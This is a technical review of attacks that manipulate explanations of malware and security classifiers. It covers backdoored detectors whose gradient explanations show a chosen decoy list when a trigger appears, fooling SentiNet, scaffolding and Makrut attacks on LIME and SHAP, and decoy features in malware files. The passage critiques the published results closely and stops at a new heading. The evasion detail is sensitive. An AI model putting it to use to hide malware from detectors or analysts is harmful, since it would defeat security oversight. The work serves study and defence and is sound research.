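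$\mathcal L_{CE}$ is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong verdict. If the detector gives the label $y$ a probability of $p$, the penalty is $-\ln p$, which is 0.11 for $p=0.9$ and 2.3 for $p=0.1$. The second term measures the distance $d$ between the detector's actual explanation $h(x;\theta)$ and the one the attacker wants for that file, $r_x$. For malware, $d$ was the mean squared error, the average squared difference over all features. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The DREBIN experiment used 0.8, so one unit of distance between explanations added as much to the loss as four units of cross-entropy.

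The same loss produces all three of the attacks that Noppel and colleagues describe. Only the label and the target explanation differ:

| Training file | Label $y$ | Target explanation $r_x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean file, in every attack | the true one | what the original detector gave |
| File with trigger, "fooling explanations" | the true one | the attacker's choice |
| File with trigger, "red herring" | the attacker's choice | the attacker's choice |
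| File with trigger, "full disguise" | the attacker's choice | what the original detector gave for the file without the trigger |

The first row keeps the attack hidden. Without it, further training would shift the explanations of ordinary files as a side effect, and anyone with an older copy of the detector could notice the difference.

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes with each parameter. If the explanation is itself a gradient, that requires a second derivative:

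$$\frac{\partial h(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial^2 f_\theta(x)}{\partial x\,\partial\theta}$$

ReLU units cause the same trouble here as in the attacks on single images. Take a network with one unit, $f(x)=v\max(0,wx)$. Its gradient is $vw$ while the unit is on and 0 while it is off. Training can make $vw$ larger or smaller, but it gets no hint about how to switch the unit on or off, because the gradient jumps between the two values. Noppel and colleagues used the same remedy and trained with softplus,

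$$\text{softplus}(x)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big),$$

with $\beta$ set to 8 in the image experiments. They put the ReLU units back before measuring anything, so the results hold for the ordinary network.

The attacker does all this work before the attack, and using the backdoor afterwards takes almost no effort. Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), includes the work on backdoors. It reports that, without a backdoor, crafting individual changes to ten images to mislead one fast explanation method took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. With a backdoor, the attacker only has to add the trigger. Noppel credits Viering and colleagues (2019) with the first backdoor of this kind, which added a channel to the network and so changed its architecture. The later attack changes only the values of existing parameters,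 so a victim who checks the architecture would find nothing wrong.

### Keeping the verdict on images

Noppel and colleagues tried the verdict-preserving attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Their network classified 91.9 percent of the test pictures correctly. The trigger, a white square with a black border, covered 1.6 percent of the picture. The target explanation was a bright square, whatever the picture showed.

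The researchers attacked plain gradients, a relevance-propagation method and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that matter most to one of the network's late layers. For each method, they tried two distance measures, mean squared error and structural dissimilarity. Structural dissimilarity compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images.

| Explanation method | Distance measure | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
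|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | squared error | 91.7% | 81.6% |
| Gradients | structural | 91.8% | 87.0% |
| Grad-CAM | squared error | 91.6% | 89.3% |
| Grad-CAM | structural | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| Propagation | squared error | 91.3% | 88.8% |
| Propagation | structural | 91.0% | 89.0% |

The false square appeared reliably under all three methods. But the attack only approximately preserved the verdict, and in the worst case the trigger lowered accuracy by ten points. That case used gradient explanations, the only kind the researchers later attacked on malware.

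Flipping the verdict was easier than keeping it. With the same trigger and target square, every picture from the other nine classes was classified as an "automobile", and accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 91.7 and 91.8 percent. The gradient explanations also came closer to the target, with an average squared error of 0.031, compared with 0.120 when the verdict was kept. This is probably because a network that flips the verdict can ignore the rest of the picture once it has found the trigger, while one that keeps the verdict still has to recognise a dog or a ship as its gradients form a square.

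In a further test, one network learned four triggers, each with its own target shape. Noppel and colleagues report that this worked nearly flawlessly, judging by examples that used squared error. The combination of gradients and structural dissimilarity failed, with explanations about 0.49 to 0.50 away from their targets on a scale where 0 means identical and 0.5 means no structural similarity. The network kept an accuracy of about 91 percent with every trigger because it had not learned the false explanations. This combination failed in the same way with a single trigger on a set of German traffic signs, where the other combinations did well and lost little accuracy.

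Inverted explanations might suit Android triage. In visual checks, inversion worked well against Grad-CAM and propagation but not reliably against gradients.

The "full disguise" attack targeted a program called SentiNet, which defends against backdoors. SentiNet cuts out the region of a picture that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto clean pictures to see whether their labels change. This works on an ordinary backdoor because Grad-CAM highlights the trigger, and the region covered about 70 percent of it. When the explanation was disguised, the region covered less than 1 percent. A classifier using SentiNet's measurements could tell triggered pictures from clean ones almost perfectly for the ordinary backdoor, but was right at most 65 percent of the time for the disguised one, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

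### The DREBIN experiment

Noppel and colleagues used 129,728 Android apps, of which 12,735 were malicious. They trained and tuned the detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. The detector used DREBIN's features but was a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, following earlier work by Grosse and colleagues. DREBIN's original linear model would not have suited the attack, because its gradient is the same for every file, so no trigger can change it.

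The trigger had to leave the malware working, so the researchers built it from web addresses, which DREBIN collects as text without checking that they exist. This detector accepts only a fixed list of features, so they used the ten addresses rarest in the training data. The target explanation consisted of the ten features most common in benign apps. They ran the whole attack ten times and averaged the results.

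| | Original detector | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.659 | 0.574 | 1.000 |
| Recall | 0.700 | 0.810 | 0.000 |
| F1 | 0.679 | 0.672 | 0.001 |
| Malware relabelled benign (attack success) | – | – | 1.000 |
| Intersection size with original explanation | – | 0.883 | – |
| Intersection size with target explanation | – | – | 0.999 |

F1 combines precision, the share of malware verdicts that are correct, and recall, the share of malware that the detector catches, into a single score. On files without the trigger, F1 barely changed, and on average about nine of the ten features in each explanation stayed the same. On files with the trigger, the tampered detector missed almost all malware and almost always displayed the target list. The tampering caused this, because the trigger addresses had no such effect on the original detector, whose F1 on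 triggered files was 0.680.

The perfect precision in the last column can be ignored because, as Noppel and colleagues explain, the triggered test files included no benign apps, so false alarms were impossible. The test on the original detector must have included benign apps, though, because its precision with the trigger was 0.658, which means it flagged some of them as malware. The two tests seem to have used different mixtures of files.

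### The tampered detector raised more alarms

Noppel and colleagues report that, on files without the trigger, recall rose and precision fell after the tampering, which happens when a detector labels more files as malware. This is at odds with their statement that the tampered models "favor benign classification" because the extra training labels all the triggered malware as benign.

For every 1,000 malicious apps in the test, the original detector caught 700. Its precision was 0.659, so it also flagged about 360 benign apps, for a total of about 1,060 alerts. The tampered detector caught 810 malicious apps and wrongly flagged about 600 benign ones. Its total was about 1,410 alerts, a third more than the original, with two-thirds more false alarms.

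The results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 for precision and 0.07 for recall, but over ten runs the change in the averages looks too large to be chance. It may have come from the training, in which Noppel and colleagues multiplied the malware samples by four. This could have made the detector more likely to label clean files as malware, with the trigger accounting for the rest of the change. The 2026 thesis repeats the figures and the claim about benign verdicts.

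This affects how easily the backdoor is noticed. A buyer who checks only F1 would see 0.672 instead of 0.679 and probably accept the detector. A security team that replaced a working detector with the tampered one would see its alert queue grow by a third and might ask why. A team that had outsourced the training from the start would have no earlier queue to compare with.

### The two lists for one app

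Noppel and colleagues print the tampered detector's explanations for one malicious app, with the package name com.CatHead.ad. The names below are slightly shortened.

| Rank | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW | ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE |
| 2 | PACKAGE_REMOVED | getPackageInfo |
| 3 | CREATE_SHORTCUT | printStackTrace |
| 4 | coverscreen.SA | Read/Write External Storage |
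| 5 | getCellLocation | Obfuscation (Base64) |
| 6 | READ_PHONE_STATE | getSystemService |
| 7 | printStackTrace | INTERNET |
| 8 | getSystemService | getActiveNetworkInfo |
| 9 | Runtime.exec | LAUNCHER |
| 10 | ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE | MAIN |

The lists share three of their ten features (ACCESS_NETWORK_STATE, printStackTrace and getSystemService), so their intersection size is 0.3. Noppel and colleagues slightly overstate the example when they take it as proof that an attacker can flip explanations completely, because those three features were already on the list and only moved up. The average of 0.999 doesn't contradict this, because it measures how close the final list is to the target, regardless of how much of the target was there before the attack.

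The seven features that disappeared are the ones an analyst would have wanted to see. The first list suggests an app that can draw over other apps, look up the phone's location from the mobile network and run system commands. The second list could describe almost any app that goes online. Its one odd entry, "Obfuscation (Base64)", might worry an analyst, even though many benign apps have it. The researchers chose the target features by how common they were, but a careful attacker would probably have left out the obfuscation feature.

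The ten web addresses, which are the real reason for the benign verdict, are missing from the second list. Saturation may be the cause, as in the toy detector $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$. If the trigger has pushed the score far enough towards benign, the addresses get almost no credit.

Noppel and colleagues do not report whether the apps they explained contained the ten target features. Plain gradients often rank absent features highly, and an analyst who looked for a listed feature and couldn't find it would know that something was wrong with the explanation. Some of the ten are probably present, since nearly all the malware in Melis and colleagues' data had the LAUNCHER entry. It is less certain that a given app writes to external storage or uses Base64. The malware experiment did not include gradient times input, which would have kept absent features off the list.

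Using one target for all files gives the attack another weakness. An intersection size of 0.999 means nearly every triggered app gets the same ten features. The list looks harmless on its own, but an analyst who opened five of these apps in a row would see the same list each time.

### From a flipped verdict to a preserved one

The malware experiment gives strong evidence that someone who controls the training of a neural detector can control both its verdict and its gradient explanation. It doesn't test whether the detector can still report malware while the explanation is misleading. The image results suggest that this should be possible, with some loss of accuracy.

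Accuracy might drop even less for malware. The network had to keep sorting the triggered pictures into ten classes, but a malware author would put the trigger only in malware. The correct verdict would always be the same, so the network could again let the trigger override everything else. Noppel and colleagues' loss function covers this case if the triggered files keep the label "malware". But their study and the thesis chapter based on it report only the flipped verdict for DREBIN, so the size of the drop is a guess.

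The attack was also tuned to one explanation method, and a false explanation made for one method often fails to carry over to another.

### Tampering aimed at LIME and SHAP

Against LIME and SHAP, an attacker who controls the detector can make it behave differently on the artificial inputs that these methods use.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, introduced a way to do this, and *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) sets out the method, called scaffolding. It was designed for fairwashing, which makes a discriminatory model look fair, and which Mia and Pritom list beside backdoors among the notable attacks on explanations. The attacker trains a random forest to tell real data from the altered copies that LIME makes, and then combines two models:

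$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x)&\text{if }x\text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x)&\text{if }x\text{ looks artificial}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the model that makes the actual decisions, and $\psi$ is an innocent-looking one that only the explanation method ever queries.

A toy malware detector shows why this can work so well. Suppose every real app has the same twenty basic features, and LIME makes its copies by dropping each feature with probability one half. Only about one copy in a million keeps all twenty, so the combined detector can recognise nearly every copy as artificial. It judges real apps by whether they can send texts, and the copies by whether they have a settings screen. LIME would then report that the settings screen drove the verdict. The verdicts on real apps don't change, so scaffolding is a verdict-preserving attack by design.

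Scaffolding needs a second model and a switch inside the detector, which someone inspecting the code might find. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) describes Makrut attacks, which need neither. According to Noppel, these attacks work because LIME fits its simple model to the detector's probabilities, while people test the detector's accuracy, which depends only on which side of the threshold each probability falls. An attacker can therefore change the probabilities without changing any verdict, as long as each one stays on the same side of the threshold.

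Suppose LIME makes four copies of a file by keeping or dropping two features, and both of the detectors below label every copy malware because its probability is above 0.5:

| Features kept | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| permission to send texts | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| settings screen | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

LIME gives the permission a coefficient of 0.3 for detector A and 0 for detector B, and these values are swapped for the settings screen. An accuracy test can't distinguish the two detectors.

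The attacker has less freedom to distort the explanation if dropping a feature changes the verdict. Suppose the permission alone decides whether a copy counts as malware. The two copies with the permission must then score above 0.5 and the other two below, and if LIME weighs all four equally, the permission always has the larger coefficient. But the difference can be tiny. With probabilities of 0.01, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.99, in the order of the table, the coefficients are 0.50 for the permission and 0.48 for the decoy feature, and a few more decoys like it could push the permission down the list.

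Hegde and colleagues tested three versions of the attack on photographs and on COMPAS, a table of data about criminal defendants. One version suppresses whatever features were relevant, another hides sensitive features, and the third is a backdoor that moves relevance away from the trigger to the opposite corner of the picture. The attacks also worked when LIME altered its copies in other ways, and with small changes they misled a third method, RISE. Noppel reports that an attacker can succeed by poisoning the training data alone, adding samples that look like LIME's altered copies and giving them suitable labels. This takes much less access than controlling the whole training process. None of these tests used malware, but poisoning may be the more realistic threat to malware detectors, because their makers collect large numbers of files from outside.

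Noppel's thesis also describes an attack that could vary the explanation from one input to the next. The attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger forces the class, then chooses an explanation to suit each picture when using the attack and forces it with small changes to the rest of the picture. Noppel tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model at the time of use. He also notes that a constrained set of features can make elaborate changes to an input difficult, and DREBIN's features constrain malware authors in this way.

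## Can an attacker who controls only the file do it?

An attacker who controls only the file may be able to do it, but there is little evidence. Most malware authors can change their own program but not the detector or the software that explains its verdicts. *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2020) introduced an attack that reportedly succeeded on at least 97.5 percent of Android test samples. When Mia and Pritom rebuilt it and tried it on Windows malware, it never succeeded. No one appears to have published an experiment in which a working malicious program was changed, run to check that it still did its harm, and then flagged by the detector with a false explanation.

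### What a file allows

A malware author can only use altered files that still run and do the same harm. For a detector with yes-or-no features such as DREBIN's, most of these files satisfy

$$\tilde x_i\in\{0,1\}\quad\text{and}\quad\tilde x_i\ge x_i$$

The attacker can usually add features but not remove them. An app that makes money by sending texts can't give up the permission to send them. According to *generating end to end adversarial examples for malware classifier*, earlier attacks on classifiers with several types of features only added features, to avoid damaging the program. Some features can be removed, such as a component's name, which a developer can change without affecting what the component does.

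Under these two conditions, a malware author can't make the smooth turn that works on images. With the score $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+x_2^2$, an image attacker could move gradually from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and shift all the relevance from the first feature to the second. A malware author who starts at $(1,0)$ can only add the second feature and arrive at $(1,1)$. The score doubles and the gradient becomes $(2,2)$, so the explanation still lists the harmful first feature, tied with the second.

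But yes-or-no features don't make gradient explanations safe. Take the rippled score $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+0.01\sin(1000\,x_2)$ and a file that has only the first feature. Adding the second feature raises the score from 1 to about 1.008. But the slope at $x_2=1$ is about 5.6, so gradient times input attributes 5.6 to the second feature and 1 to the first. The slope describes how the score would change at values such as 0.999, which no real file has and where training did nothing to control the score.

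Some image attacks need very little knowledge of the network. Besides the one by Pesce and colleagues, *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that needs only the classifier's raw outputs and the explanation. It uses an evolutionary search, which tries random variations and builds on the best. For malware, then, secrecy about the network may be less of an obstacle than the difficulty of making small changes. An image attacker can blend in a faint copy of another picture, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't. An evolutionary search could add whole features instead, though many of the resulting files would not work.

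Changing one feature often changes others too. In DREBIN, a single added call to a protected function can create two features, one for the call and one for the permission it uses. Suppose an attacker adds a call as a decoy, and the call has a harmless name and a weight of 2.5, while the permission has an alarming name and a weight of 2.7. The explanation would then list the permission above the decoy, adding another reason to suspect the file.

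Web addresses, which Noppel and colleagues used as a trigger, have fewer side effects but make poor decoys, because an analyst who sees ten unknown addresses on the list would probably look them up.

Crowding out, in which decoys outrank the harmful features in the explanation, suits these constraints best. It only requires additions to the file, it works when features can change only in whole steps, and it still works if the classifier's score rises. The attacker still has to know which harmless-looking features carry large weights.

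### Adding bytes instead of features

Detectors that read raw bytes give the attacker more freedom. Program files can contain data that never runs, and adding more of it doesn't have to change what the program does. The rest of the file is harder to change safely, because inserting a single byte can shift everything after it, so that addresses stored elsewhere point to the wrong place.

The search also has to end on real bytes. MalConv represents each byte with eight embedding numbers. A gradient search can produce any combination of these numbers, but only 256 combinations correspond to bytes. In a toy version with one number per byte, suppose the available bytes are at 0, 1 and 3, and the attacker's ideal value is 1.9. The nearest byte is at 1, where the explanation may be quite different from the one the attacker wanted.

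Gradient explanations of MalConv pass relevance back through each filter only to the stretch of bytes that produced its strongest response. If the harmful code gives a response of 0.8, added bytes that give 0.7 get no relevance from that filter, but added bytes that give 0.9 get all of it. An attacker whose added bytes produce the strongest response in enough filters could therefore remove the harmful code from the explanation, whereas in DREBIN the harmful features keep their weights and only rank lower. The verdict would depend on how the later layers use the stronger responses.

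However, the decoy is less convincing to an analyst. A highlighted range of meaningless bytes doesn't suggest a harmless function, as a settings screen would, and someone who opens the file may take it as a sign of tampering. The decoy also competes with the file headers, which MalConv already relies on heavily. Earlier research such as *Adversarial Malware Binaries* altered bytes to evade the detector, which supports the idea that programs can still work after such changes, but it did not try to steer an explanation.

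### The 2020 attack on gradient explanations

Kuppa and Le-Khac designed their attack for someone who can't see inside the detector. They tested it on three security datasets, including DREBIN's, with matching models, and report that it could manipulate the explanation alone or both the explanation and the verdict. The attack targeted gradient-based explanation methods, which Mia and Pritom say included integrated gradients and relevance propagation.

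In Mia and Pritom's account, the attacker starts with a small set of samples and their explanations. An algorithm uses them to estimate what ordinary data look like and what ordinary explanations look like. The attacker then picks a target explanation and searches for a change $\delta$ that affects few features and minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \Delta_{\text{boundary}}+\Delta_{\text{explanation}}+\text{penalty}(\delta)$$

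The first term controls where the sample lies relative to the line between malware and benign software. The second pulls the explanation towards the target, and the penalty keeps the change small. The estimate of ordinary data is meant to keep the altered sample plausible, but it only measures how closely the sample's numbers resemble those of other samples. It doesn't test whether a program with those numbers would run.

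The attack measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two lists of shares that each add up to 1:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The 97.5 percent figure comes from Mia and Pritom, who give it as the lowest success rate that Kuppa and Le-Khac reported for the verdict-preserving attack on DREBIN, over 1,000 test samples. DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists Kuppa and Le-Khac's study among those that count an attack as successful when it passes a preset threshold, so the success rate depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

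Mia and Pritom set their threshold at 0.05. Suppose the explanation gives three features relevance shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the target is 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The divergence is 0.007, so the attack counts as a success even though the top two features are still in the wrong order. With an explanation of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a target of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.10 and the attack fails. The threshold is therefore stricter when a few features dominate than when relevance is spread evenly. Without the feature lists, readers can learn little from a success rate about what an analyst would have seen.

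### Six attacks on security data

Mia and Pritom tried six published attacks, all designed to leave the detector's verdict unchanged, on tables of data about phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. Their malware table described 140,849 benign and 75,503 malicious samples. They removed correlated features, leaving 28 numerical features and one categorical feature. They then trained four detectors, which correctly classified 91 to 98 percent of the malware table's test samples.

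| Attack | What changes | Who can do it, according to Mia and Pritom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | the detector's scores | auditor | hid the chosen feature in all four datasets |
| Scaffolding | the detector | auditor | hid the chosen feature in all four datasets |
| Makrut | the detector's parameters | auditor | reduced the chosen feature's relevance in all four datasets |
| Biased sampling | SHAP's background data | auditor | distorted explanations in all four datasets, less strongly |
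| Data poisoning | the sample | anyone | malware example: ranking almost unchanged, correlation 0.92 |
| Black box (Kuppa and Le-Khac) | the sample | anyone | malware: 0 of 50 attempts |

All four attacks that worked need more than control of the file. Scaffolding and Makrut replace or retrain the detector. Mia and Pritom assign Makrut to an auditor in their table but to a model developer in their text. The developer fits better because Makrut requires full control over the model.

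Output shuffling wraps the detector in a program that swaps the scores of neighbouring samples according to one feature. In the phishing example, the feature recording whether a site used HTTPS fell from second place in the SHAP ranking to last. Two variants that swapped scores differently did not produce a misleading SHAP explanation there.

In biased sampling, the attacker gives some of SHAP's background samples more weight so that a chosen feature appears less important, without changing the detector or the files. The new weights have to stay close to the original ones to avoid notice. On the intrusion data, with a simple linear detector, the importance of a failed login changed sign. Mia and Pritom tried four versions of SHAP, and results were more erratic with two of them.

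These attacks also had an easier task because they only had to hide one feature, an aim borrowed from fairwashing. For malware, the feature was "Subsystem", a header field that specifies what kind of environment a program needs from Windows. Hiding it would hardly mislead an analyst about what the malware does. The two attacks on the sample had to reproduce a whole target explanation, so the contrast in the table reflects both their harder goal and their more limited access.

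### Why the two attacks on samples failed

The data poisoning attack has a misleading name, because Mia and Pritom class it as a change to the sample being explained. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes altered copies of the sample and combines those whose SHAP values and feature order are closest to the target.

For one malicious sample and a logistic regression detector, the correlation between the feature rankings before and after the attack was 0.9227, where 1 means no change. Mia and Pritom used Spearman's formula,

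$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places feature $i$ moved and $n$ is the number of features. This is a poor measure of a red-herring attack, because it treats all places in the list alike. If the features in places 4 to 6 take over the top three places from the original ones, six features move three places each. With 29 features, the correlation is still 0.987, although an analyst who reads three entries sees a completely different list.

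So a correlation of 0.92 can't show by itself that the attack failed. Mia and Pritom add that mainly the lower-ranked features moved, which is enough to show that it failed on this sample. They also say that only neighbouring features changed places, which can't be quite right. Fourteen swaps between neighbours, the most that 29 features allow without moving any feature twice, would give a correlation of 0.993, so some features must have moved several places.

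The failure is odd in another way, because a linear detector should be an easy target. If SHAP treats the features as independent, the credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $\bar x_i$ is the feature's average in the background data. Suppose the weight is 2, the average is 1 and the sample's value is 3. The credit is 4, and an attacker who wants a credit of 1 just sets the value to 1.5. Anyone who could choose every value freely could produce almost any explanation this way and keep the total score the same. The result therefore suggests that the genetic search was poor, or that its limits got in the way, and not that SHAP explanations of linear detectors are stable.

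Keeping feature values valid may be the harder problem. If the feature in this example is a count, it can't be 1.5. Mia and Pritom found that data poisoning pushed some features far above their usual range. The black-box attack gave website names fractional lengths.

For the black-box attack, the researchers took 50 samples from each dataset and tried to mislead integrated gradients and DeepLift, a method that compares each unit's activity with a reference value. An attack counted as successful only if it kept the prediction and brought the explanation within 0.05 of the target. The success rate was 8 percent for fraudulent shops and zero for the other three datasets. The 50 malware samples took 22.13 hours, about 27 minutes each.

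The only example presented as a success produced an explanation with a rank correlation of 0.975 with the original. Replacing the top three entries in a list of a dozen features would lower the correlation to 0.81 or less, so this attack left most of the ranking unchanged.

Zero successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent, far below 97.5 percent. But the test did not exactly repeat the 2020 experiment. Kuppa and Le-Khac had published no code, so Mia and Pritom rebuilt the main steps themselves. They also used a few dozen mostly numerical features instead of DREBIN's huge set of yes-or-no features. The original method may work better on DREBIN, or the 2020 result may depend on details that the rebuilt version lacked.

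### What "anyone" would need

Mia and Pritom say anyone could carry out these two attacks, but both require more than control of the file. The genetic algorithm compares the SHAP values of every altered copy with the target, so the attacker needs an explanation for each one. The black-box attack also needs explanations for its starting samples, and must then check whether each change brings the explanation closer to the target. "Black box" means only that the attacker can't see the detector's parameters.

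Whether a malware author can get these explanations depends on the product. An attacker who can run the same detector and explainer privately has everything the attacks require. One who sees only "malware" or "benign" cannot measure progress towards a target, but could train a substitute detector on public data and prepare the file against that, hoping that the real detector's explanation will be similar. However, two detectors can treat the same file differently, as a linear detector and a random forest did with the three text-message components in the SmsWatcher alert.

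The attacker would also have to guess the explanation method. Mia and Pritom tested one of the two attacks only against SHAP and the other only against integrated gradients and DeepLift.

### Explanations that move while predictions hold

With random forests and similar detectors, an explanation may also shift under changes too crude to affect the verdict. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) compared random forests with XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They used one dataset of phishing websites (Phishing URL), two of network intrusions (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT) and one of encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021). None contained malware files, and the paper lists malware classification as a gap in the study.

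Rajhans and Khawarev's main attack, ZOO, estimates a slope for each feature by changing it slightly and measuring how the score changes. Decision trees give the same score until a feature crosses a threshold, so most of the estimated slopes for XGBoost are zero. ZOO then has no useful direction to follow, and they describe its changes as effectively random noise.

They still measured how far the SHAP values moved. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change allowed to any feature, in standard deviations, and let $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ be the average change in the SHAP values over all features and test samples. The Explainability Stability Index is

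$$\text{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon_{\max}=0.3$. If the SHAP values move in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the index is 0.5. If the smallest change moves them as far as the largest, it is close to 0.

| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under ZOO | ESI |
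|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL | random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.287 |
| Phishing URL | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.214 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.056 |

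XGBoost's accuracy barely changed on three datasets and fell noticeably on UNSW-NB15. Its index was between 0.056 and 0.159, compared with 0.140 to 0.287 for random forests. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an attack too weak to fool a classifier can still make its explanation misleading.

A toy detector shows how a small change to a sample can alter the explanation but not the verdict. The detector starts with a score of −1, adds 3 if $x_1>0$ and 1 if $x_2>0$, and labels the sample malware if the total is above zero. A sample with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=0.01$ scores 3. Lowering $x_2$ to −0.01 reduces the score to 2, so the verdict stays the same. But if $x_2$ is above zero in half the background samples, its SHAP value falls from +0.5 to −0.5. A sample far from the decision boundary can cross many such thresholds, each with a small effect on the score, and keep its label.

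The index doesn't measure how much the explanation changed, though. Multiplying every shift by 1,000 leaves it the same, because the formula divides by the largest shift. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge this and advise reading the index as a profile of one model. They tested ten values of $\varepsilon$, including zero. If they computed the index with the trapezoidal rule, as they did for average accuracy, and the shifts never shrank as $\varepsilon$ grew, the lowest possible value would be 1/18, or 0.056. XGBoost reached exactly this value on HIKARI-2021, so the smallest change apparently moved its explanations about as far as the largest one did, but the index doesn't show how far that was.

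The comparison between random forests and XGBoost is also uncertain. In five repeated runs, random forests scored higher every time on UNSW-NB15, four times on each of the phishing and HIKARI-2021 datasets, and three times on NF-ToN-IoT. A stronger attack based on random search kept the order on the phishing data and UNSW-NB15, produced a tie on NF-ToN-IoT and reversed the order on HIKARI-2021. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the reversal to the way the index is scaled, since XGBoost's SHAP values moved about ten times as far as the random forests' did. Elsewhere they warn that the two detectors' SHAP values are in different units, so the tenfold difference is hard to interpret.

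The study did not measure changes at the top of the feature ranking, which matter most for a red-herring attack. An average over all features can rise because a few large values grew, even if their order stayed the same. ZOO also had no target explanation, so the study did not test whether an attacker could put a chosen decoy feature first. The study's strongest implication is that when a correct verdict survives small changes, we cannot assume that its explanation does too.

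### From a table to a working program

Changing a row in a table of features is much easier than changing a program so that its features match the new row. Researchers call the first a feature-space attack and the second a problem-space attack. Mia and Pritom's experiments and those of Rajhans and Khawarev are all feature-space attacks. Rajhans and Khawarev let each feature vary independently, even though the number of packets in a network connection limits the number of bytes. They concede that some of the altered rows describe traffic that could not exist.

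Removing correlated features, as Mia and Pritom did, doesn't solve this. It removes statistical overlap from the table, but the discarded features still exist in the program and may have to change with the ones that remain. As a result, a row can look ordinary even if no working program could produce it.

These feature-space results therefore don't show that a working file can produce the same false explanation. The failures don't show that crowding out is impossible with a working file either, because both attacks tried to match a complete target explanation, which crowding out doesn't require. A direct test would add harmless-looking material to a malicious program, run the original and modified versions in isolation to confirm that they behave alike, and extract the features again from the modified file. The detector would have to flag both versions, and the test would then compare their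 top-k lists.

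## How reliable are these explanations when nobody is attacking?

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same verdict, even when nobody has tampered with the file or the detector. In two studies of malware detectors, the feature lists from two methods shared fewer than three features in ten on average. An explanation can also look absurd because it correctly describes something absurd that the detector has learned. An analyst needs to know the extent of these problems in the absence of an attack to recognise a red herring.

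### MalConv and the file header

In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that reads up to 1 MB of a file. They needed a baseline input that carried no information for the network, and considered an empty file and a file of zeros. They chose the empty file because it produced no response, whereas MalConv gave the file of zeros a 20 percent probability of being malware.

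A Windows program begins with headers, which tell the operating system how to load it, followed by sections of code and data. In the breakdown that Demetrio and colleagues published, the code section had a large influence on the verdict, but two of the headers had more. The DOS header, a leftover that modern Windows mostly ignores and is nearly identical in every program, also had some influence. Given the code section's large influence, Demetrio and colleagues overstate their result when they write in the abstract that MalConv learns nothing meaningful from the code and data sections.

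If the explanation is right, MalConv learned a shortcut, a pattern that separates malware from benign files in the training data but has nothing to do with harm. But the explanation may be wrong, and MalConv may rely on the code.

Suppose a file scores 0.95 and the explanation gives most of the credit to the header. An experimenter can test this by replacing the header with an ordinary one from another program. If the score falls to 0.35, the detector was using the header. If it only falls to 0.93, the explanation is probably wrong. It could still be right if the code alone is enough to keep the score near its maximum, so the experimenter should also change the code alone, then both together. Another check replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, note that some explanation methods give much the same result after this,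 so their output can't be much evidence of what the network learned.

In a related test, Demetrio and colleagues changed only bytes in the DOS header of 60 malicious programs, using gradients to choose the new values. MalConv then classified 52 of them as benign. This shows that MalConv is sensitive to bytes that should not matter, which supports the idea that it relies on a shortcut. But carefully chosen values can have an effect that ordinary header bytes never have. Earlier attacks had misled MalConv with bytes added at the end of a file, and nobody took that as evidence that it normally relies on the end of a file. The test also changed only the DOS header, while the other two headers had the most relevance. The strongest evidence for a shortcut is that the header attack needed far fewer bytes than the earlier ones.

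### A similar result with the opposite conclusion

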